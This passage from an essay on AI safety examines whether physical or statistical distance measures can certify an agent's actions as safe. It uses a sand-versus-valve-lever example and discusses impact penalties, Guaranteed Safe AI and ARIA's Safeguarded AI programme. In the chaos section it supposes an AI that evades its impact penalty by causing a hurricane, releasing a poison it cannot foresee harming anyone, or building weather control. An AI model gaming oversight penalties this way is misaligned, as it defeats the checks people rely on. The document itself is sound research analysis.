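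A nonlinear change of coordinates, however, can change which states a density-based detector flags. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that density rises where a change of coordinates squeezes points together and falls where it spreads them out. Suppose a car's recorded speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 30 m/s, and a detector with an exact density model flags the 5 percent of states with the lowest density. If the model uses speed, the density is the same everywhere and no state stands out. If it uses kinetic energy, the detector flags everything above 28.5 m/s. If it uses pace, in seconds per metre, the detector flags everything below 1.5 m/s.

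Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable invertible change of coordinates can give the points any densities, and can even reverse their ranking by density. More data or a better model doesn't remove this dependence on coordinates. They conclude that detecting anomalies by density rests on unstated assumptions about the coordinates, and that designers should state them.

### Whether a distance oracle is a weaker demand

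Plaut and colleagues argue that detecting unfamiliar states is more tractable than constructing a full encoding. Whether it is depends on what the oracle must do. If it must return the distance to the nearest state in any set, an engineer can give it single-state sets and get the distance between every pair of stored states. With enough straight-line distances, the engineer can reconstruct the encoding, apart from a shift, rotation or reflection, so requiring such an oracle is at least as demanding as requiring the encoding.

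But in each round, their algorithm only checks whether the nearest state with the proposed action is farther away than ε, and so "unfamiliar". The safety bound holds if the agent loses little by acting alone whenever the answer is "familiar". The bound on questions requires "unfamiliar" answers to become rare as the agent stores more states. The defence is right in the sense that a detector meeting both conditions would not have to compute a distance at all.

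It is hard to know whether a given detector meets them. Existing benchmarks count unfamiliar images, not losses. A more relevant test would let the mentor control the machine while the agent records what it would have done. For every state that the detector calls familiar, engineers would check whether the mentor chose the same action. The agent would have lost nothing if the actions matched and at most 1 if they differed. The share of disagreements is therefore an upper limit on the average loss, and engineers can measure it without causing a catastrophe. If 3,000 independent cases produced no disagreement, they could be 95 percent confident that the true share is below 0.1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take three million cases without a disagreement.

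Some disagreements are unavoidable. Le Lan and colleagues prove that if the states form one connected space and there are finitely many actions, a policy that never switches abruptly must always choose the same action. A mentor who sometimes brakes and sometimes doesn't must therefore switch somewhere, and states just on either side of that point will get different actions. Reviewers would have to judge whether the difference matters there. The test also covers only the kinds of situation that arise while the mentor is in control, so rare hazards would have to be staged or simulated.

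Two further checks would take little work. Engineers could count questions over a long run to see whether their share falls. They could also record the same situations in other units, or mix the inputs with an invertible matrix, then retrain the detector and see whether its answers change. Many current encoders would probably fail this second check, because mixed inputs made the learned distances much worse in the tests by Luo and colleagues.

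## Physical distances for an agent acting anywhere in the world

Distances computed from outcomes can only reflect dangers that somebody has recorded, simulated or described. The laws of physics apply everywhere, including in situations nobody has recorded, so a distance based on them might avoid this limit. It would be most useful for an agent that can act anywhere, such as a program that directs robots and orders goods over the internet. No engineer could choose coordinates and weights in advance for every situation such an agent might meet.

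### The sand and the lever

Two events can test each candidate distance. In the first, wind shifts 1,000 tonnes of sand by 1 m across an empty desert and harms nobody. In the second, a finger moves a 10 g valve lever by 1 cm and releases a toxic gas into a crowded building. A useful distance must assign a small value to the first event and a large value to the second.

Optimal transport defines the distance between two arrangements of matter as the smallest total of mass times distance moved needed to turn one into the other. Bisimulation metrics use the same idea with probability in place of mass. Under optimal transport, moving the sand comes to 1,000,000 kg m and moving the lever comes to 0.0001 kg m.

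If moving the lever can raise the risk from 0 to 1, the Lipschitz constant L is at least 1/0.0001, or 10,000 per kg m. Multiplying this by the sand's distance gives a bound of ten billion on how much the wind can change the risk, which is uninformative because risk never changes by more than 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, the certified ball has a radius of 0.000001 kg m, so an agent leaves it by lifting anything heavier than one gram by one millimetre.

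Measuring the distance after the gas has spread doesn't help much. If 100 kg of gas travels 100 m on average, the distance grows to 10,000 kg m and L could be as low as 0.0001 per kg m, but the bound for the sand is still 100. The measurement also comes too late, because the agent has to decide before it touches the lever.

A distance based only on mass also ignores what the matter is made of. Replacing a glass of water with an equally heavy glass of poison of the same density doesn't change where the mass is, so the distance is zero and no finite L is large enough. An engineer could track each substance separately, but would then have to choose another weight for replacing one substance with another.

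### Atoms, displacements and work

Arbital's *Low impact*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, considers a measure that adds up how far every atom is expected to end up from where it would have been if the AI had done nothing. The measure is meant to penalise large side effects, so that an AI told to paint all cars pink would do so without disturbing much else. The table gives the values of this measure and four others for the two events, assuming quartz sand with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and an iron lever that takes a force of one newton to move.

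| Distance | Sand | Lever | L, at least | Bound on the change in risk from the sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass times displacement | 1,000,000 kg m | 0.0001 kg m | 10,000 per kg m | 10 billion |
| Sum of all atoms' displacements | 3.0 × 10³¹ m | 1.1 × 10²¹ m | 9.3 × 10⁻²² per m | 28 billion |
| Root of the sum of mass times squared displacement | 1,000 √kg·m | 0.001 √kg·m | 1,000 per √kg·m | 1 million |
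| Greatest displacement of any particle | 1 m | 0.01 m | 100 per m | 100 |
| Work done | 4.9 million J | 0.01 J | 100 per J | 490 million |

(The third row extends the kinetic-energy metric for one rigid body to all matter.)

The last column is the sand's distance divided by the lever's. This ratio has no unit, so converting units doesn't change it. It varies by a factor of 280 million across the rows but never falls below 1, where the bound would start to become informative.

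The greatest displacement works best of these distances because it ignores mass. For a rigid body's clearance, L is at most 1 under this distance, and no data are needed to show it. But that bound doesn't cover the danger from the lever, which doesn't depend on clearance. If L is 100 per metre there and the tolerance is 0.01, the agent may not let anything in the world move by more than 0.1 mm.

If the distance between two states is the difference in their mechanical energy, some physical changes also have distance zero. The sand lies still on level ground before and after the wind moves it, so its mechanical energy is the same, as is that of a lever that slides sideways. Measuring work instead avoids this problem by counting friction, but the amount of work depends on how the change is made. Moving the sand on rollers would take far less work than dragging it, and a spring-loaded lever may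 need only a touch.

All these distances depend only on what moves and how far, or on how much force it takes, so they give the same value to moving the gas valve's lever and moving an identical lever on a drinking fountain. Since L has to allow for the gas, an agent with a tolerance below 1 can't certify that filling a cup with water is safe.

Separate constants would solve this, as they did for metres and kelvins. An engineer could assign 100 per metre to the gas lever and zero to the fountain and the dune. This is routine work in a chemical plant with a list of valves. For the whole world, the list would have to include every small object that can set off a large effect, such as matches, light switches near a gas leak, and the keys of any keyboard that can send an order.

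The number of coordinates is another obstacle. Suppose a storeroom contains 100 objects and each can slide along its own shelf, which gives 100 coordinates. With the settings that Plaut and colleagues chose for their agent with a mentor, the default learner alone would ask roughly 934,000 random questions in a million rounds. Halving the bound on total regret takes about 6 × 10⁶⁰ times as many rounds.

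### Positions and momenta together

The table describes only where things are, but danger also depends on how they move. In mechanics, a complete state lists the position q and momentum p of every particle, and the set of all such states is called phase space. The laws of mechanics give this space two structures that are the same for any choice of position coordinates and matching momenta.

One is volume. If a cloud of possible states moves according to the laws, its shape may become very complicated, but its volume stays constant. The other is the symplectic form, which takes two small changes of state and returns the number

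Δq · Δp′ − Δp · Δq′.

For one particle on a line, this is the area of the parallelogram that the two changes span, in joule-seconds.

Neither structure is a distance. The symplectic form is zero when applied to any change and itself, so it can't serve as the length of that change. It is also zero when applied to the sand's move and the lever's move in the test, because everything is at rest before and after, so both moves change only positions.

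We can't construct a distance from these two structures either. Replacing every position q by cq and every momentum p by p/c, where c is any positive number, leaves each product of a position and a momentum unchanged. The rescaling therefore preserves the volume, the symplectic form and the form of the equations of motion. A distance that depended only on these would also stay the same, so a shift of 1 m would be as long as any smaller shift. If the distance is continuous, the 1 m shift must then have length zero, which no metric allows. A similar argument ruled out a distance between rigid poses that ignores both frames.

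This leaves a lot of freedom. Under Euclidean distance on the raw numbers, a 1 m change in position initially counts as much as a 1 kg m/s change in momentum. After a rescaling with c = 1,000, the same change in position counts a million times as much as the change in momentum.

A particular physical system can fix the exchange rate between position and momentum. If a mass m swings on a spring at angular frequency ω, its energy is p²/(2m) + mω²q²/2, so a displacement of one metre contributes as much energy as a momentum of mω times one metre. For 10 g at 100 radians per second, that momentum is 1 kg m/s. The same 10 g floating freely has no frequency and so no such rate. Planck's constant doesn't supply one either, because it gives only a natural unit of area in phase space, which doesn't determine the ratio of momentum to position.

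### Distances that cover every possible event

Instead of asking how far matter moves, one can ask how differently things may turn out. Let P and Q be the probabilities of everything that could be the case in two situations. Their total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that any event A can show:

TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A.

Catastrophe is one of these events, so its probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and there is no need to estimate L or choose a weight. The distance doesn't use coordinates, so it stays the same under any change of units or any invertible nonlinear change of coordinates. If both situations develop under the same laws, the distance also can't grow over time, so the constant of 1 still holds for a catastrophe a century from now.

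The drawback is that almost any two states count as far apart. Suppose a robot knows a cup's position with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm. Moving the cup by 1 mm gives a distance of 0.9999994, because the two sets of likely positions hardly overlap. To stay within a tolerance of 0.01, the robot may move the cup by at most 0.0025 mm. If it knows the positions of a million grains of sand equally well and shifts them all, each may move by at most 2.5 nanometres.

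In the test, the sand, the lever and nearly every other visible change have a distance close to 1. The bound of 1 is correct for the lever but uninformative for the sand. An agent that asks for help whenever a state is far from known ones would have to ask every time.

Quantum mechanics has a similar measure called the trace distance, the largest difference in probability that any measurement could show between two quantum states. In a simple model, each of the lever's roughly 10²³ atoms has its own wave packet with a spread of 0.01 nanometres. Moving the whole lever by about 6 × 10⁻²⁵ m, far less than the width of an atomic nucleus, then gives a trace distance of 0.01.

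Total variation and optimal transport each measure the largest difference between two situations that can be found by asking a given set of questions. Total variation allows every yes-or-no question, while optimal transport, by Kantorovich duality, is limited to averages of quantities that change by at most 1 per metre. An engineer could choose another set, such as the concentrations of certain gases in occupied rooms. This would give a usable distance, but the engineer would have to know which gases are dangerous. If the only question is whether a catastrophe happens, the distance is the difference in risk.

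If a distance is always near its maximum, the agent with a mentor never stops asking. An AI penalised in proportion to its impact has the opposite problem. Arbital points out that the penalty no longer influences its choices, since it is the same for every action. Early tests might not reveal this problem, because a simple AI may model the world as a small set of causes and effects, most of which its actions don't change. A more capable AI would realise that each of its actions affects every particle within reach, if only slightly.

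### Chaos

Two states that are close now may not stay close. In a chaotic system, small distances grow on average in proportion to e^(λt), where t is time and the rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. If the risk has a constant L₀ as a function of the state at time t, its constant as a function of the present state can be around L₀ · e^(λt). The certified radius then shrinks by a factor of e^(λt).

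Choosing another distance doesn't help, because a bi-Lipschitz change, which multiplies distances by factors between two positive constants a and b, leaves long-run exponential rates the same. It changes the rate measured over a time t by at most ln(b/a)/t. For example, switching one axis from metres to millimetres makes b/a 1,000, so the rate measured over 100 days changes by at most 0.07 per day. On a closed and bounded region, any two smooth metrics differ only by such a change, so the long-run rate λ is the same for both.

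The growth rate differs enormously between systems. Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that small differences between possible orbits of the inner planets grow by a factor of e about every five million years, so the growth over a ten-year spacecraft mission is negligible. In air, each molecule collides about seven billion times per second and travels around 200 times its own diameter between collisions. A small sideways displacement therefore grows roughly 200-fold per collision, or by a factor of about 10¹⁶ in a nanosecond.

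Engineers can still predict the pressure in a tyre, because pressure is an average over so many molecules that their individual paths hardly matter. How much L grows therefore depends on which variables affect the risk, as well as on the horizon. Weather is an intermediate case. If small differences in it double every two days, L grows about 33,000-fold in a month.

However, L is bounded when the present state is uncertain. Suppose every position has a random blur with standard deviation σ. The total variation distance between two blurred states that differ by a small shift is at most 0.4 times the shift divided by σ. Since total variation doesn't grow with time, L can never exceed 0.4/σ, however chaotic the system is. Chaos can therefore make an ordinary distance as demanding as total variation, but not more so. With a blur of 0.1 mm, the bound is 4,000 per metre. If L₀ is 1 per metre and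 L grows at the rate λ, it reaches this bound when λt is about 8.3. The certified radius for a tolerance of 0.01 is then 0.0025 mm, the same as for the cup.

Chaos can stop an impact penalty from restraining an AI. Arbital gives the example of an AI whose every action eventually rearranges the atmosphere. If the air molecules will all end up somewhere else anyway, deliberately causing a hurricane adds hardly anything to the penalty. Counting only foreseeable effects might fix this, but then an AI could release a poison without penalty as long as it couldn't foresee who would be hurt. The AI might also build a system to control the weather, so that its later actions no longer disturb the atmosphere.

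*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) tries to define low impact in general, so that an AI wouldn't change the world extensively even if its goal was dangerous. According to Arbital, critics found problems with most of Armstrong's early suggestions. Arbital also proposes a more modest use, in which an AI sorts the effects of its plan by size and asks its operators about the large ones. This resembles asking a mentor, and it fails the same test. If the effects are sorted by mass times displacement, the valve lever ranks below the sand, with a value ten billion times smaller.

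### Guarantees from a physical model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach that in principle needs no distance measure. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how an AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the model. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

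"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A learned simulator whose workings nobody understands ranks near the bottom. Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the basic laws of physics rank near the top. An abstraction replaces detailed states with coarser ones, for example the positions of molecules with a pressure. It is sound if it includes every outcome that the detailed laws allow.

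Dalrymple and colleagues believe that current physical theories are completely accurate in the domains that matter here, since effects such as quantum gravity seem irrelevant to present AI systems. The specification would also require the system to stay within those domains. They call this approach very ambitious because producing and checking models based on these theories would take an immense amount of computing. They suggest building the models from approximate modules, much as science treats a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms.

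This approach avoids some of the problems with the sand and the lever. The verifier checks whether the model allows any forbidden outcome, and changing units or coordinates only relabels the outcomes. The lever's small mass doesn't matter if the model includes the valve and the gas behind it. But the specification still has to define which outcomes are forbidden, and physics doesn't determine that. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physical dynamics isn't enough for safety. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that people can't deduce from physical laws alone and have to infer from observations.

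Chaos also affects the calculations, because a verifier that covers a continuous range of starting states must bound how far those states spread. If neighbouring states separate at the rate λ, sound bounds on individual trajectories must widen at least that fast until they cover every state the system can reach.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that chaos and complexity make accurate models impossible. Their main reply is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and an ε of one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 70 percent for an hour but only 0.02 percent for a day. A guarantee over a long period therefore needs an extremely reliable model, and somebody has to justify the value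 of ε.

They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But releasing the gas requires predicting only what one lever does, while a guarantee has to cover every lever and every other way of causing harm. Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but it isn't evidence that the assumptions hold.

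### The dispute over what such guarantees can cover

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* collects the main objections and answers them. Andrew Dickson argues that any proof will apply only to a simplified and uncertain representation of the world, and at best over short periods. The proofs would also need detailed data about initial conditions. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but no guarantee that the landing would succeed and none against a defective transistor in the computer. Tom Dietterich says that safety in an open world can't be proved because the proof would require a perfect account of what one doesn't know.

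In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises the more basic problem that much of the relevant science doesn't exist. Hatfield-Dodds says that a large share of human RNA is unknown, and that structures whose function nobody understands were recently discovered in the gut. Proofs about such systems would also require quantum chemistry. An unknown mechanism is a bigger problem for a distance measure than an unknown constant, because nobody can weight a coordinate that isn't in the model.

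The reply agrees that a model is never the world but says it doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. This kind of bound needs less information about the starting state than an exact prediction. The reply also proposes a monitor that compares observations with the model while the system runs and switches to a more cautious controller if they don't match.

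Its biological example is a proof that a virus can't infect people. According to the reply, this doesn't require simulating the whole body. A program could check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, modelling each pair within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus enter a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies. Like a Lipschitz bound, it is cautious, but it is based on a known mechanism of harm instead of a distance. It doesn't cover harm by routes other than entry into cells.

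The reply on short horizons describes a design with two controllers, one advanced and one cautious. The advanced controller may act as long as the cautious one could still bring the system back to safety, so the verifier only has to look about two steps ahead. If distances grow exponentially at a rate of 1 per second, they grow by a factor of 1.2 over two steps of 0.1 seconds, but by a factor of about 10²⁶ over a minute. The short check is therefore far easier, but someone must already have proved that the cautious controller keeps the system safe from then on. For the car in front of a wall, the cautious controller is full braking and the proof is the stopping distance. Nobody has an equivalent of full braking for an agent whose actions may include sending messages to strangers.

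The reply accepts this kind of limit. It describes guarantees as best suited to domains that scientists understand well and that are "not dominated by chaotic dynamics", such as electrical grids and supply chains. It excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what individual people do. It proposes seeking generality through many separate guarantees, each for a narrow domain.

The sand and the lever aren't a problem in a bounded domain such as a plant, because its engineers can list the valves, give each one a coordinate and leave the desert out of the model. A distance then works because people who know the plant chose the variables. But the guarantee applies only inside the plant, and an agent that can act anywhere could leave, so something else has to keep it there. Many narrow guarantees together make a general one only if somebody shows that they cover everything the agent can affect.

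Learned world models have not solved this problem. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review that cites 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions don't establish safety. The two test events illustrate why. If errors are measured as mass times displacement, a model that always misplaces the lever by 1 cm but predicts everything else perfectly has a negligible average error. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes turning the dynamics learned by neural networks into verifiable predictions as an open engineering challenge, and recommends combining such models with control theory or formal verification.

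### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple directed the programme at first. The original 2024 plan was to use advanced AI in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. A successful demonstration was meant to build consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers, systems that check its outputs before they take effect.

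ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports the first large change. The programme stopped looking for a team to develop specialised AI for its tools because Dalrymple now expected general AI models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, explains in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million intended for this work went to the tools instead. Ammann also considers a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before.

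The programme also cancelled a planned second round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity because of the speed of AI progress, according to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which ARIA says has proved false. Existing projects on physical systems, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their scheduled end. New funding is open only for cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

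ARIA doesn't say that physical models failed, so the change isn't evidence that they can't work. But the programme, which ends in late 2027, will produce less evidence on the question than planned. Software is also a much easier case. A program's state consists of exact bits, so nobody has to weigh metres against kelvins or worry about growing rounding errors. Ammann points to an earlier US programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. That result concerned attacks on the software, and a proof about the helicopter's flight would have needed a model of the air.

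The revised plan still names energy, transport and medical devices as later goals. It also mentions climate and weather models, but suggests that for such subjects the tools may have to check whether a model is consistent instead of whether it is correct.

### A dilemma, and how much of it is proven

Distances based on movement or work put the lever's two positions close together, so L must be so large that even harmless changes exceed the tolerance. Total variation and trace distance keep L at 1 but put nearly all visibly different states far apart. With either kind of distance, the agent can hardly ever act without asking. The thermodynamic distances considered for the reactor fail because they can be zero between contents that will stay stable and contents that are about to explode.

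Part of this is a theorem. Suppose one constant L has to cover the whole world, and some event C can change the risk by 1. Then L is at least 1/d(C), where d(C) is the distance between the states before and after C. The agent can certify a harmless event H with a tolerance of τ only if L · d(H) is at most τ. It follows that

d(H) ≤ τ · d(C).

With a tolerance of 0.01, moving the gas lever must count at least 100 times as much as moving the sand. The same minimum ratio must hold between every fatal event and every harmless event that the agent should be free to cause. Any distance that gives the gas lever and the fountain lever the same value violates this condition.

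Some distances meet the condition, such as the earlier sum of a scaled distance and the difference in risk. If the scaled distance is mass times displacement divided by a billion kg m, the sum is 0.001 for moving the sand and about 1 for moving the lever, but computing it requires the risk function.

It is unproven whether physics alone could supply such a distance. A proof that it can't would need a definition of which distances count as physical, and the sources for these arguments don't contain one. So the dilemma is a pattern among the candidates tried so far, and a better candidate may exist.

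The effort needed to undo an event ranks the two events correctly only if somebody has already decided that the people matter and the arrangement of the grains doesn't. With enough trucks, people could move the sand back in a few days, while nobody can revive the people the gas killed. But nobody can return every grain to its exact place either, so restoring the exact state would take practically infinite effort for both events.
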